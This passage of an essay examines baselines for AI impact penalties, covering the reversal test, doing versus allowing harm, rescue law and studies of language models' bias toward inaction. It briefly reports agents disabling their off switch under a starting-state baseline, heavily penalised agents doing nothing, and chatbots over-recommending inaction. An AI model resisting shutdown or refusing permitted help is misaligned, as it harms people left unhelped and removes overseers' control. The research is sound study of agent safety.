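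Saving a life is a bigger benefit than improving one, so the result need not reflect any special attachment to the present. Engelmann and Waldmann model the value of a rescue as the step from a critical condition to health plus the step from death to the critical condition. These add up to the difference between health and death, so the person's present condition cancels out and the rescue is compared with inaction.

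### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) proposed a way to detect status quo bias, which is a preference for a state merely because it is the present one. When someone thinks that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences overall, the test is to ask whether decreasing it would be bad too. If they say yes, they should be able to explain why the present amount can't be improved in either direction. If they can't, they have reason to suspect a bias. Bostrom and Ord's main example was human intelligence. People who oppose raising it rarely want to lower it either.

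Suppose a penalty uses the starting-state baseline and the absolute difference in the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. The agent then receives the same penalty, 5*β*, for releasing 5 tonnes as for removing 5 tonnes. Penalising the two equally makes sense only if the present amount is about right or if change itself does damage. The first condition is implausible for carbon dioxide, but it is reasonable for a thermostat that Alice has just set to 20 degrees, since she could have chosen 19 or 21. The reversal test therefore helps to distinguish cases where people have arranged things to suit themselves from cases where they haven't.

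Bostrom and Ord add a "double reversal" test for people who object that change is disruptive. In their story, a chemical in the water supply threatens to lower everyone's intelligence, and people prevent this with a treatment that raises it permanently. Later the chemical disappears, leaving everyone more intelligent than before. If nobody would then want to reverse the treatment, people had no good reason to object to higher intelligence.

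The same thing can happen with the carbon penalty. A fire releases 5 tonnes, and the agent removes 5 tonnes to restore the starting level. Some years later, a growing forest absorbs another 5. The air is now 5 tonnes below the baseline, and the agent could reduce its penalty by releasing that amount, which hardly anyone would want. A penalty that counted only increases would remove this incentive, but its designer would already have decided that more carbon dioxide is worse.

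### Reasons for caution that survive the test

Changing an arrangement can be disruptive even when the new one is better. If a robot moves every desk in an office, people lose a day's work finding their things. Bostrom and Ord accept that such disruption counts against a change, but a single disruption may be small beside a benefit that lasts for years. Of the standard baselines, stepwise inaction reflects this best, because the robot is penalised only when it moves the desks. With the starting-state baseline, the robot is penalised for as long as the desks stay in their new places, long after everyone has got used to them.

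A robot also has reason to leave things alone when it doesn't know which changes would be improvements. Suppose a room is at 20 degrees, its occupant prefers 22, and their discomfort is the square of the difference. Discomfort is 4 now, and would be 1 at 21 degrees and 9 at 19. A robot that doesn't know which direction is better and moves the temperature one degree at random would produce an average discomfort of 5, so it should leave the thermostat alone even though 20 isn't the best setting.

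This defence has a limit that the numbers make plain. If the robot has more than a 62.5% chance of picking the right direction, changing the temperature is better on average than leaving it. The case for protecting the present thus weakens as an agent learns more about what people want, while a fixed *β* stays the same. (Where a mistake would be irreversible, the robot should of course demand better odds.)

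People also come to rely on conditions that nobody chose for their benefit. Suppose a dam flooded a valley sixty years ago, and families have since built houses and docks around the lake. Raising the water would flood the houses, and lowering it would strand the docks. The water level was arbitrary when the engineers set it, but it now passes the reversal test because people have adapted to it.

If an agent drained the valley, a penalty on changes to the water level would count the dock owners' losses, but not what the villagers lost when the lake covered their village, because that happened before anyone switched the agent on.

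## Is doing nothing morally neutral?

With an inaction baseline, an agent that does nothing has an impact of zero, even if someone nearby dies and the agent could easily have prevented it. Suppose a swimmer will drown unless a robot beside the pool throws a lifebelt that is within its reach. The deviation is 1 if the swimmer is alive in only one of the actual and baseline worlds, and the penalty applies once.

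| Baseline and deviation rule | Robot stands by | Robot throws the lifebelt |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction or stepwise inaction, truncated difference | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction or stepwise inaction, absolute difference | 0 | *β* |
| Starting state, either rule | *β* | 0 |

The truncated difference gives the robot no reason to help, and the absolute difference penalises the rescue. The starting-state baseline favours the rescue, but by creating the same incentive that led an agent to take the sushi.

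In the discussion of the post on baseline trade-offs, Adam Shimi asked whether an impact measure could distinguish a default in which someone dies from one in which nobody does. Vika replied that impact measures don't make such judgements. In her view, if nobody deploys the agent and someone dies, the death is not the agent's responsibility or part of its impact. She thought Shimi's intuition came partly from the word "killing", which already implies responsibility.

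However, the robot beside the pool can help, while an undeployed agent can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's objection to treating these two situations alike. Someone who doesn't exist or can't act has no part in a death, but if a person could have prevented it and chose not to, the death is a consequence of that choice.

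### Killing and letting die

In 1975, James Rachels described two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones comes in meaning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him drown. Rachels thought Jones no better than Smith. He concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, so if most killings are worse than most failures to save, something else must explain the difference.

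Scott Hill argues that the two cases don't match, because Jones could choose between killing and letting die while Smith could not. Hill thinks a third man who found his cousin drowning and killed him anyway would be worse than both. Frances Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if that would bring the boy back to life. Shelly Kagan argues that a single pair of cases can't establish a general rule, because a factor can matter in one setting and not in another.

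Warren Quinn's reply is the most useful for a designer. He holds that the distinction concerns how much justification an act needs, and that two unjustified acts can be equally bad. The police need less justification than a neighbour to enter someone's home without permission, yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. Smith and Jones both lack any justification, so comparing them shows little about how much justification each kind of act needs.

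An impact penalty sets a price in a similar way. Let *D* be the number of deaths the agent causes and *A* the number it could have prevented but allows. A general penalty would be

$$\beta_D D + \beta_A A.$$

An inaction baseline with the truncated difference sets $\beta_A$ to zero. If Rachels is right, $\beta_A$ should equal $\beta_D$ when all else is equal. Philippa Foot, who defended the distinction, held that rights against interference are generally stronger than rights to aid, which suggests that $\beta_A$ should be smaller than $\beta_D$ but still positive. Her view therefore supports a zero weight less than it might seem to.

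Fixed weights don't fully capture Foot's view, either. If $\beta_D$ is 10 and $\beta_A$ is 2, the agent would kill one person to save six, because killing one counts as 10 and letting six die counts as 12. Foot thought it wrong for a judge to have an innocent man killed to prevent a riot that would kill five. Someone who thinks it wrong however many people the riot would kill needs a separate rule against killing, because no finite ratio of weights would forbid the killing in every case.

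### Where philosophers draw the line

Foot's distinction between doing and allowing harm depends on the agent's relation to the sequence of events that leads to the harm, not on whether the agent acts. An agent does harm by starting the sequence or keeping it going, and allows harm by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it or by failing to stop it. She also thought that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance, although he has done nothing.

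An inaction baseline doesn't always match the ordinary distinction between killing and letting die. In an example from Jeff McMahan, a man learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give 10% of the man's income to save lives in a poor village. He telephones to stop the payment. In another, someone jumps from a burning building and an enemy pulls away the safety net. In both cases, more people die than if the man or the enemy had done nothing, so an inaction baseline counts both acts as having an impact. Most people would say that the man merely allowed the villagers to die but that the enemy killed the person who jumped. McMahan explains this difference partly by who provided the protection, which a comparison of outcomes doesn't show.

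Some philosophers have tried to define allowing harm by a comparison similar to a baseline. On one proposal, an agent allows a harm if it would have happened had the agent never existed. Kagan's counterexample is a king who refuses food to his starving younger brother. Without the king, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, yet the king has only let him die. Alan Donagan instead uses what would have happened if the agent had not acted at the relevant moment, which is close to the stepwise inaction baseline.

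Harms that an agent has already set in motion are difficult for either inaction baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which a woman poisons a teapot in the morning, and somebody will drink from it in the afternoon unless she warns them. If she can either give the warning or save five strangers from drowning, it seems she must give the warning. But if five people are going to drink the tea, and she can reach them only by driving over an unconscious man on a mountain path, it seems she must not drive over him.

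The inaction baseline gives the right answer when the road is clear but the wrong one when the man is in the way. Leaving the five to drink incurs a penalty of 5*β* and driving over the man incurs *β*, so she drives over him. The stepwise baseline with the truncated difference rightly gives her no reason to drive over the man, but it also wrongly gives her no reason to warn anyone when the road is clear, just as the car in the red-light example had no reason to brake.

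### Does the permission to stand by extend to machines?

Quinn and Fiona Woollard defend the distinction between doing and allowing harm by appealing to what belongs to a person. Quinn argues that if others could injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would not really be his own. Woollard adds that people also need some protection from demands to use their bodies and belongings for others. A constraint on doing harm protects people from being harmed for others' gain, and a permission to allow harm limits the demands on them. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that Quinn has not explained why negative rights in particular deserve priority, a gap that Woollard's account tries to fill.

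A robot beside a pool can violate a swimmer's rights just as a person can, so the constraint against doing harm should apply to it too. The permission not to help is harder to extend to robots. Kamm points out that reasons based on an agent's personal point of view may not apply to machines without subjective experiences. Throwing a lifebelt requires no personal sacrifice from the robot, though it may take a little of the owner's time or money. The owner's loss is a reason to limit the robot's duty to help, but hardly a reason to eliminate it.

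There is also a middle view, on which an omission counts if the agent had a duty to act. Richens and colleagues' choice of a different default for a doctor and a bystander fits this view, which would also count a lifeguard's failure to act. The three views support different comparisons:

| View | Standing by while the swimmer drowns | Comparison it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Killing and letting die are equally bad in themselves | counts as much as drowning the swimmer, other things being equal | the best outcome the agent could have brought about |
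| Killing is harder to justify | counts, but for less | inaction for harms done, with a smaller charge for harms allowed |
| Omissions count where there is a duty | counts for a lifeguard, not for a stranger | what the agent had a duty to do |

None of these rows gives an unqualified inaction baseline. It comes closest to the third, for an agent with no duty to help anyone.

### The duty to rescue in law

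Legal systems disagree about whether a stranger has a duty to help. Section 323c of the German Criminal Code makes it an offence not to help in an accident, a common danger or an emergency if help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of the person, in particular if they could help without substantial danger to themselves and without breaching other important duties. The maximum sentence is one year in prison. Article 223-6 of the French Penal Code covers anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in peril when they could do so, personally or by calling for help, without risk to themselves or others. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison and a fine of €75,000.

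Under the common law in England and most of the United States, a stranger can generally watch someone drown without committing an offence. The exceptions are for people who have a duty to act. Parents must protect their children, and people can acquire duties through a contract or by taking charge of someone who needs care. A person who has created a danger may also have to deal with it. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. A few American states have added a general duty to help by statute, and breaching Vermont's carries a fine of up to $100.

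Germany and France punish failure to rescue less severely than killing. Intentional killing in Germany normally carries at least five years in prison, and murder in France carries up to thirty. But a German parent who lets a child drown can be guilty of homicide, because section 13 of the German Criminal Code treats some omissions as equivalent to acts when the person had a legal duty to prevent the result. German law therefore imposes a small penalty on strangers who fail to help and a large one on people with a special duty, while the common law usually punishes only people with a special duty. A designer who followed German law would need to put a positive weight on deaths the agent allows. A designer who followed the common law could set that weight to zero, unless the agent's job was to protect people.

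### How people judge omissions

Psychologists use the term omission bias for a tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions, or to prefer the omissions. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested it in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). Participants imagined an epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the disease but could kill some children, and participants gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. Someone who cared only about a child's chance of survival would accept any rate below 10. Many gave a much lower figure. The average among reluctant participants was about 5, which is the threshold for someone who counts a death from the vaccine as twice as bad as a death from the disease.

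Participants were even more reluctant to vaccinate when told that the vaccine was dangerous only to an unidentified group of children, although the overall risk was the same. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb later disputed the method and found no general bias against vaccination when they used different procedures. The finding about moral blame has more support. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* reports a replication in which people tended to judge behavior as more immoral, and the person as more responsible, when they saw a stronger causal link and more intent.

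Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) collected a much larger sample in *The Moral Machine Experiment*. Visitors to a website in 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They preferred the car to stay on course rather than swerve, but this was the weakest of the nine preferences the researchers measured. People were about 6 percentage points more likely to choose an outcome if the car stayed on course, compared with about 51 points if more lives were saved.

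The researchers sorted countries into Western, Eastern and Southern groups by their answers. Only the preferences for sparing pedestrians and for sparing people who obeyed the law appeared about equally strong in all three groups, so the strength of the preference for inaction also varied between them. The visitors were volunteers, mostly young men, so the averages may not represent whole countries.

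People's answers also depend on which outcome they take as normal. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe plan was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble. When it was described as one in which 400 would die, 22% did. Critics have suggested that the intuition about doing and allowing is just this dislike of losses. Kamm replies with a case in which a driver is taking five people to get antivenom before a plague of snakes arrives. She holds that the driver may not run over a healthy person in the road to get there in time, even though the five would also be losing their lives rather than missing a gain.

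### Do language models favour inaction more than people do?

Language models now give advice on such dilemmas. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared their responses with people's. The first of its four studies gave 13 moral dilemmas to 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1), according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting broke a moral rule. The bias also appeared in a second study, with 474 people and reworded dilemmas, and in a third based on everyday problems from Reddit.

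The models also tended to answer "no", which people did not. 404 Media gives the example of a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. One version asks whether you would leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you would stay on the call instead of helping. Answering "no" to both is inconsistent, because the first "no" means you would not help and the second means you would.

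The fourth study compared versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version was strongly biased towards inaction and towards "no", but the version before chatbot training and a version trained on data from psychology experiments were not. This suggests that training a model to be a well-behaved assistant produces or strengthens these biases, at least in this family of models.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested more models on 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend could kill it to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend will do so only if the driver tells them to, and in the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. If the driver does nothing, the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second. A model that recommends doing nothing in both versions is favouring inaction rather than a particular outcome.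 The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
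| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |

The larger model favoured inaction less in all three families where Lee and colleagues compared two sizes. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose action in both versions more often than it chose inaction in both, so a low score for omission bias doesn't mean that a model ignores the default. These figures probably overstate how common the bias is in ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed. Eight models chose inaction in both versions about 30% of the time on these dilemmas, but only about 12% on a sample of the rejected ones.

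A more serious weakness is that answering "no" always means choosing inaction in this test. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would separate the two explanations, because a model that tends to choose inaction would answer "yes", while one that tends to answer "no" would still do so. The test also has no human participants, so it can't show whether the newer models favour inaction more than people do.

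*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could also change models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements did not stand. In Lee and colleagues' study, asking models to reason step by step reduced the average rate of inaction in both versions from 30% to 14%, but raised the rate of action in both versions from 6% to 14%. Asking them to imagine the default reversed, much as in Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, increased inaction in both versions to 57%.

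The evidence that models favour inaction more than people do is therefore fairly good for the four models in the 2025 study but weak for later models. All the models in the table are older than the leading systems of late 2026.

### What a common judgement can prove

None of these studies shows whether the preference for inaction is right. Even if 90% of people judged killing to be worse than letting die, Rachels could still say they were mistaken. Calling the preference a "bias" doesn't show that it is wrong either, because doing so assumes that the default should make no difference. A driver who neither tells the friend to kill the deer nor stops the friend may believe the decision is the friend's. Lee and colleagues would count this as omission bias, though they say their measure does not imply that action or inaction is morally better.

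The distinction is harder to defend in the vaccine case, because the same child faces both risks and presumably has no preference between dying of a vaccine and dying of a disease. By the study's figures, a parent who refuses a vaccine with a death rate of 6 in 10,000 accepts 4 extra deaths in 10,000 to avoid causing one. Whether a parent may do that is still a moral question.

Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that moral disapproval affects whether people describe behaviour as doing or allowing. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, makes a similar point, that people are quicker to see harm in acts they think wrong. If people judge blame before they classify a case, their classification is not independent evidence that a designer can use to decide who deserves blame.

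### Restraint as part of a role

A designer can use an inaction baseline without believing that doing nothing is blameless. Vika sees its purpose as filtering out effects that the agent did not cause. A designer may also want an agent that doesn't attempt rescues on its own initiative, for reasons unrelated to whether failing to help is wrong.

The agent may not be competent to help. Suppose one swim in 10,000 ends in an emergency, and the robot recognises every emergency but also mistakes 1% of ordinary swims for one. It will then raise about 100 false alarms for each real emergency. If it dives in each time, it may injure far more people than it saves.

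The agent may also lack the authority to intervene. A hospital's delivery robot might judge, even correctly, that a patient needs a drug, but the hospital has given that decision to people who are accountable for it. People can also plan around a machine that stays within its job. If a cleaning robot were penalized for every death it could have prevented, it would have reason to leave the floor dirty and look for people to save, and nobody could predict where it would go or what it would do.

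Restraint can also go too far. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that if doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it, people should do as little as possible, since almost any act may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only if the behaviour raises someone's risk of harm beforehand. An AI agent with a heavy impact penalty can also end up doing little or nothing, as some did in SafeLife.

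Concerns about competence, authority and predictability can give some agents reason not to intervene, but they don't apply to a robot that a pool has installed as a lifeguard. Nor do they give an ordinary pool robot reason to stay silent, since calling a human lifeguard takes little skill and leaves the decision to someone with authority. In French law, calling for help can be enough to meet a bystander's duty.

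As with the lifebelt, the inaction baseline gives the robot no reason to make that call. A designer who wants the robot to call could make raising the alarm the default action instead of the no-op. The robot would then incur the penalty if it stayed silent while the swimmer drowned.

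## Is choosing a baseline a technical decision or a value judgement?

In the 2020 discussion of baseline trade-offs, Adam Shimi asked whether an impact measure should include an evaluation of its own baseline. If the baseline describes what should happen, the agent should be penalized for changing it, but if it describes something that should not happen, such as a car killing a pedestrian, the agent should act differently.

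Vika replied that the baseline represents what happens by default. It filters out effects that the agent did not cause, so that the agent has no reason to interfere with them. Specifying what *should* happen usually requires human input for each new environment, which impact measures try to avoid. Alexander Turner raised the same difficulty when he asked how you know what should happen.

Turner's own position was less neutral than that question suggests. He wrote that people are already steering the world towards their goals, and that each baseline rests on a different assumption about how to use that information. He also raised the idea of training a "dumber" policy to stand in for inaction, which would help the baseline encode what should happen normally.

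The assumptions he had in mind come from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) and are about how the environment came to suit the designer's true goal. Each is either true or false, like any technical assumption, but nobody can check it without some idea of what that goal is.

### The case for a technical decision

Whether an agent caused a change seems to be a question of fact. If a river floods a field while a robot mows a lawn a mile away, the robot did not cause the flood, whether people think the flood is good or bad. A designer who wants to penalise only the changes an agent causes therefore has a technical reason to prefer an inaction baseline to a starting-state baseline.

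Designers can also compare baselines by experiment. When Turner and colleagues changed only the baseline, one agent stopped the pallet and another put the vase back on the belt. Anyone who repeats the tests should see the same behaviour, whatever their values.

On this view, values belong in the reward and the deviation measure. In the example of the pedestrian and the pigeon, Vika relied on the deviation measure to penalise the death more, because a death eliminates more options. The vat experiment in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) supports this view, since an extra reward led the agent to rescue people without changing the baseline. In one world, where a single blow smashes every vat next to the agent, the agent took a longer route to a spot from which it would break only the occupied vat.

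The choice of baseline might hardly matter for catastrophes. Turner distinguishes two purposes of impact measures: stopping a very capable agent from seizing power, and preventing smaller side effects, such as running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. He thinks that a clean solution to the first problem, if there is one, won't need to represent what things mean to people. Naiff and Goel expect people to agree more about impact than about value. They write that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful but disagreed about whether it was good. All three standard baselines would count the invasion as an enormous change.

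### Testing the technical case

The experiments show what each baseline leads an agent to do. Calling that behaviour a fault also requires a standard, which in the grid worlds was a hidden performance function representing the designer's preferences. Suppose the person at the end of the conveyor belt is allergic to fish and doesn't know that the dish contains any. The agent with the starting-state baseline still takes the sushi away, but the same action now protects the person from an allergic reaction.

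This does not refute the technical view. When somebody else has specified the load a bridge must carry, an engineer's choice between two beams is technical. The choice of baseline can be technical in the same way for a designer who has already decided that people should get their sushi. But an impact penalty is meant to cover effects that nobody has specified, and for those effects there is no agreed standard to test a baseline against. Tong and colleagues knew in advance that the person in the vat would matter, so they could write that they had expected their agent's detour.

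The deviation measure certainly needs values. Naiff and Goel retell an example in which an AI's actions tilt the Earth's mass slightly to one side, which over a billion years shifts the orbits of the planets. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. Turner accepts that the choice between pigeons and cats depends on values. He adds that penalties based on the agent's own options would miss a vase broken on the other side of the planet, because the agent was never going to use it.

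The claim about catastrophes is partly right. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* allows a test with numbers. It compares an agent's performance *V* with two values, both judged by the designer's true preferences. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a world that bears no relation to what the designer wants, like a city in the building game Minecraft after someone has replaced every block at random. Performance is *η*-catastrophic if

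$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

When $V^{\emptyset}$ is the larger of the two, *η* is the share of the difference that the agent has destroyed. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline value by only a tiny share.

In the paper's grid-world example, the orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8. Of this, 4.1 is what the world would be worth if it stayed as it was at the start, and 3.7 comes from improvements people would later make. A starting-state baseline would leave out those improvements. The table shows how low performance must fall under each comparison.

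| Comparison | Value | Half destroyed | 90% destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody deploys the agent | 7.8 | 3.9 or less | 0.78 or less |
| World stays as it was at the start | 4.1 | 2.05 or less | 0.41 or less |

An agent that ruins nearly everything counts as catastrophic in both rows. But an agent that freezes the world as it found it, so that nobody can improve anything again, has a performance of 4.1. It has destroyed 47% of the value compared with the world without the agent, and none compared with the starting state.

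The choice of baseline also matters for disasters that the agent merely allows. If a reactor will melt down unless the agent intervenes, the meltdown is a huge change when measured against the starting state, but no change when measured against inaction. Even when two baselines classify the same outcomes as catastrophes, agents using them may behave differently. In Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent with the starting-state baseline disabled its off switch, while the agents with the other two baselines left it alone. Sudden destruction that the agent itself causes can be expected to count as a large impact under all the standard baselines, but this is only one important class of catastrophe.

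### The case for a value judgement

Naiff and Goel conclude that the concept of low impact should derive from values, because it depends on features of the world that people care about. They set aside the starting-state baseline because so much stagnation doesn't seem desirable in the real world, which is a reason about what people want. But they distinguish impact from value. They would call restraining someone whom a model suspects of planning a crime high-impact, even though it might be slightly beneficial on balance.

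Beckers and colleagues, who model harm, say that anyone who claims an action harmed someone has to justify two choices, the default and the measure of how well off the person is. The right measure is not always obvious. When a parent refuses a child ice cream, for example, Beckers and colleagues would consider measuring how well off the child is by the parent's view of what is good for the child.

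A baseline can also bring in values that nobody chose individually. Koen Holtman, another participant in the 2020 discussion, observed that "not too different from the world that already exists" is a short instruction that contains an enormous amount of human meaning, as long as that world is the real one. The existing world includes property boundaries, working hours and water rights, so an agent that protects the existing world also protects these.

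*Can the science of well-being be objective?*, by the philosopher of science Alexandrova, offers a more exact test. Alexandrova calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it makes an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is mixed, because researchers must first decide whether well-being consists in positive emotions, satisfaction with life or good functioning.

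Alexandrova distinguishes this from other ways values enter science. Researchers might study side effects because they care about safety, or demand more evidence before declaring a robot safe. Neither decision affects what "side effect" means in their results.

By her test, "the robot moved four more chairs than it would have moved by doing nothing" is an ordinary factual claim, even though it contains a baseline, while "the penalty reduced harm to the office" is a mixed claim. A comparison can therefore be free of value judgements until someone uses it to represent harm or what an agent should avoid.

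The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted to keep value judgements out of science. A researcher can follow him by making mixed claims conditional, for example "*if* impact means departure from inaction, this penalty reduces impact." She then takes no position on what impact ought to mean. Alexandrova objects that this only moves the value judgement, since somebody must still decide which definition to put after the "if". Researchers can leave that decision to their readers, but an agent has to act on one definition.

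### Two farms and a gate

An invented example shows how much can depend on that decision. A gate divides 100 units of water a day between two farms. Farm A now gets 80 units and farm B gets 20. Silt is blocking B's channel, and if nobody touches the gate, A will get 100 and B nothing. An agent could instead set the gate to give A 60 and B 40. The table uses the truncated difference, so each figure is the number of units that farms lose compared with the baseline.

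| Baseline | Shares of A and B | Agent sets 60 and 40 | Agent leaves the gate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 80 and 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Inaction | 100 and 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 50 and 50 | 10 | 50 |

The starting-state baseline ranks the two options equally. Leaving the gate alone ranks higher under the inaction baseline, and acting ranks higher under the equal-shares baseline. The stepwise baseline gives the same figures as inaction because the agent makes only one decision. These results differ even if everyone agrees about the silt, the gate and the amounts of water.

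The example also tests the claim that a designer can leave values to the deviation measure. Suppose B's crops are dying and the designer makes each unit that B loses count ten times. With the starting state as the baseline, the penalty for leaving the gate alone rises from 20 to 200, which breaks the tie in favour of acting. With inaction as the baseline, the penalties stay the same because B has no water in that baseline to lose, so no weight on B's losses can make the penalty favour acting. The designer can at most produce a tie, by not counting A's losses at all.

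The agent would still set the gate to 60 and 40 if the task reward for doing so were more than 40*β* higher than the reward for leaving the gate alone. To set such a reward, the designer would have to think of B's water beforehand, as Tong and colleagues thought of the person in the vat.

If the designer rewarded gains as well as penalising losses, the fixed baseline would cancel out. If every unit were worth the same, the agent would be indifferent, because the total is always 100. If each unit were worth twice as much to B, acting would be better by 40 under all three baselines. But "twice as much" is a judgement about the relative importance of the two farms, so the designer would have replaced one value judgement with another that is easier to see.

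### Does disagreement prove a value judgement?

Mount Everest is higher above sea level than Mauna Kea in Hawaii, but Mauna Kea is taller when measured from its base on the sea floor. Geographers who use different reference points are answering different questions, and nobody concludes from this that they have different values.

The same could be said of the water table. Its first row shows how much the farms lose compared with their shares today, the second how much they lose because of the agent, and the third how far they fall short of equal shares. Each row correctly answers a different question, and a technician who knows which question the water board is asking can choose the baseline without having an opinion about farming. The different verdicts by themselves therefore show only that someone needs to say what the measurement is for.

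Sometimes the purpose of the measure determines the baseline. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a designer is deciding whether to deploy an agent, so the natural comparison is with not deploying it. Someone checking whether the gate's motor slipped overnight would compare today's setting with yesterday's. In Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being*, Alexandrova herself asks for definitions that are fit for purpose, which includes being reasonably simple and usable with the available evidence. By that standard, the lack of a good simulator is a legitimate reason for using a starting-state baseline.

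Besides answering a question, however, a penalty influences how much water B gets. The purpose "count only what the agent causes" is clear and leads to the inaction row, but using it to guide the agent means deciding that the agent should not be penalised for standing by while B loses its last water. The purpose "do no harm to either farm" doesn't select any row until someone has decided what each farm is owed.

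The value judgement therefore comes in when choosing a purpose for the agent, if the people affected would choose different ones, and when interpreting a purpose such as avoiding harm, because "harm" is already an evaluative word. In the sushi world, the choice of baseline seems purely technical because everyone wants the person to have their dinner, but the owners of the two farms would notice the value judgement immediately.

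### How recent papers justify their baseline

Tong and colleagues begin by observing that consequences are good or bad only relative to some reference. They then give two reasons for choosing the stepwise baseline. One is technical: it avoids penalizing the same action repeatedly. The other is that doing nothing incurs no penalty, which may or may not be an advantage. In the story behind their experiment, an agent that did nothing would leave a child in a vat of water.

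Other papers build the comparison into their definitions. Overman and Bayati define the attainable utility penalty using a "distinguished baseline action" and adjust the strength of the penalty during use. Their method gives a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Someone must already have decided which outcomes are undesirable, and the guarantee gives no reason to choose one baseline action over another.

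*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale for rating the severity of tool-using agents' actions. The scale is based on whether an effect reaches other people, whether it gives anyone lasting access, and whether the environment offers an operation that restores the prior state. Writing a draft is reversible because the draft can be discarded, but deleting a file without version history is not. Since the scale refers to the prior state, its baseline is the state before the action. Deleting a file that a virus was about to destroy would therefore count as just as irreversible as deleting a healthy file. That may suit a scale for comparing attacks, but a designer who used the scale for a penalty would also be adopting its baseline.

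### Declaring the baseline

Alexandrova describes two dangers of mixed claims. One is inattention, when researchers don't notice the value judgement they are making. She reports a UK Treasury economist telling a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis is simply what evaluation *means*. The other is imposition, when researchers apply a standard that the people they study have good reason to reject.

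Declaring a baseline helps keep the choice from being overlooked, but it does much less to stop the choice from being imposed on the people it affects. The owner of farm B would still have no water after reading in the gate's documentation that the agent compares everything with inaction.

The contract in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* is the most thorough declaration among these papers. Besides the safe default, the parties agree how quickly and cheaply an agent must be able to reverse an action for it to escape pricing. They also agree on a boundary within which they add up exposure, such as one company's payments over a rolling period. If $\Phi(E)$ is the total charge for a cumulative exposure *E*, an action that adds $\Delta E$ costs

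$$\Phi(E+\Delta E)-\Phi(E).$$

The agent then can't reduce its total penalty by splitting an action into smaller ones. Suppose the penalty is $\Phi(E)=E^2/100$, where the exposure $E$ is the number of units the agent has taken from farm A. Taking 40 units at once incurs a penalty of 16. Taking them in four steps of 10 incurs penalties of 1, 3, 5 and 7, which also add up to 16. But if the contract opened a new account every week and the agent took one step a week, each step would incur a penalty of 1, for a total of 4.

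A declaration therefore has to cover more than the baseline. Requiring one also doesn't settle who gets to make it. If the contract is between the agent's operator and an insurer, neither farm has agreed to its terms.

### Reporting results under several baselines

Researchers could report the whole table of water losses and let readers choose a baseline. This works best when the baselines agree. Suppose the agent had a third option that gave A 60 units and B none, and let 40 drain away. The losses would be 40 against the starting state, 40 against inaction and 50 against equal shares. Setting the gate to give A 60 and B 40 leads to losses of 20, 40 and 10. That is at least as good against every baseline, so readers can reject the wasteful option without choosing one. Similarly, one of Alexandrova's rules for mixed claims is to check whether the value presuppositions are invariant to disagreements.

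The three rows conflict on the original two options, so the designer has to choose a rule for combining them into one answer, and this is another value choice. Averaging the rows produces a tie, with 23.3 for both acting and leaving the gate alone. Comparing the worst figure for each option favours acting, at 40 against 50.

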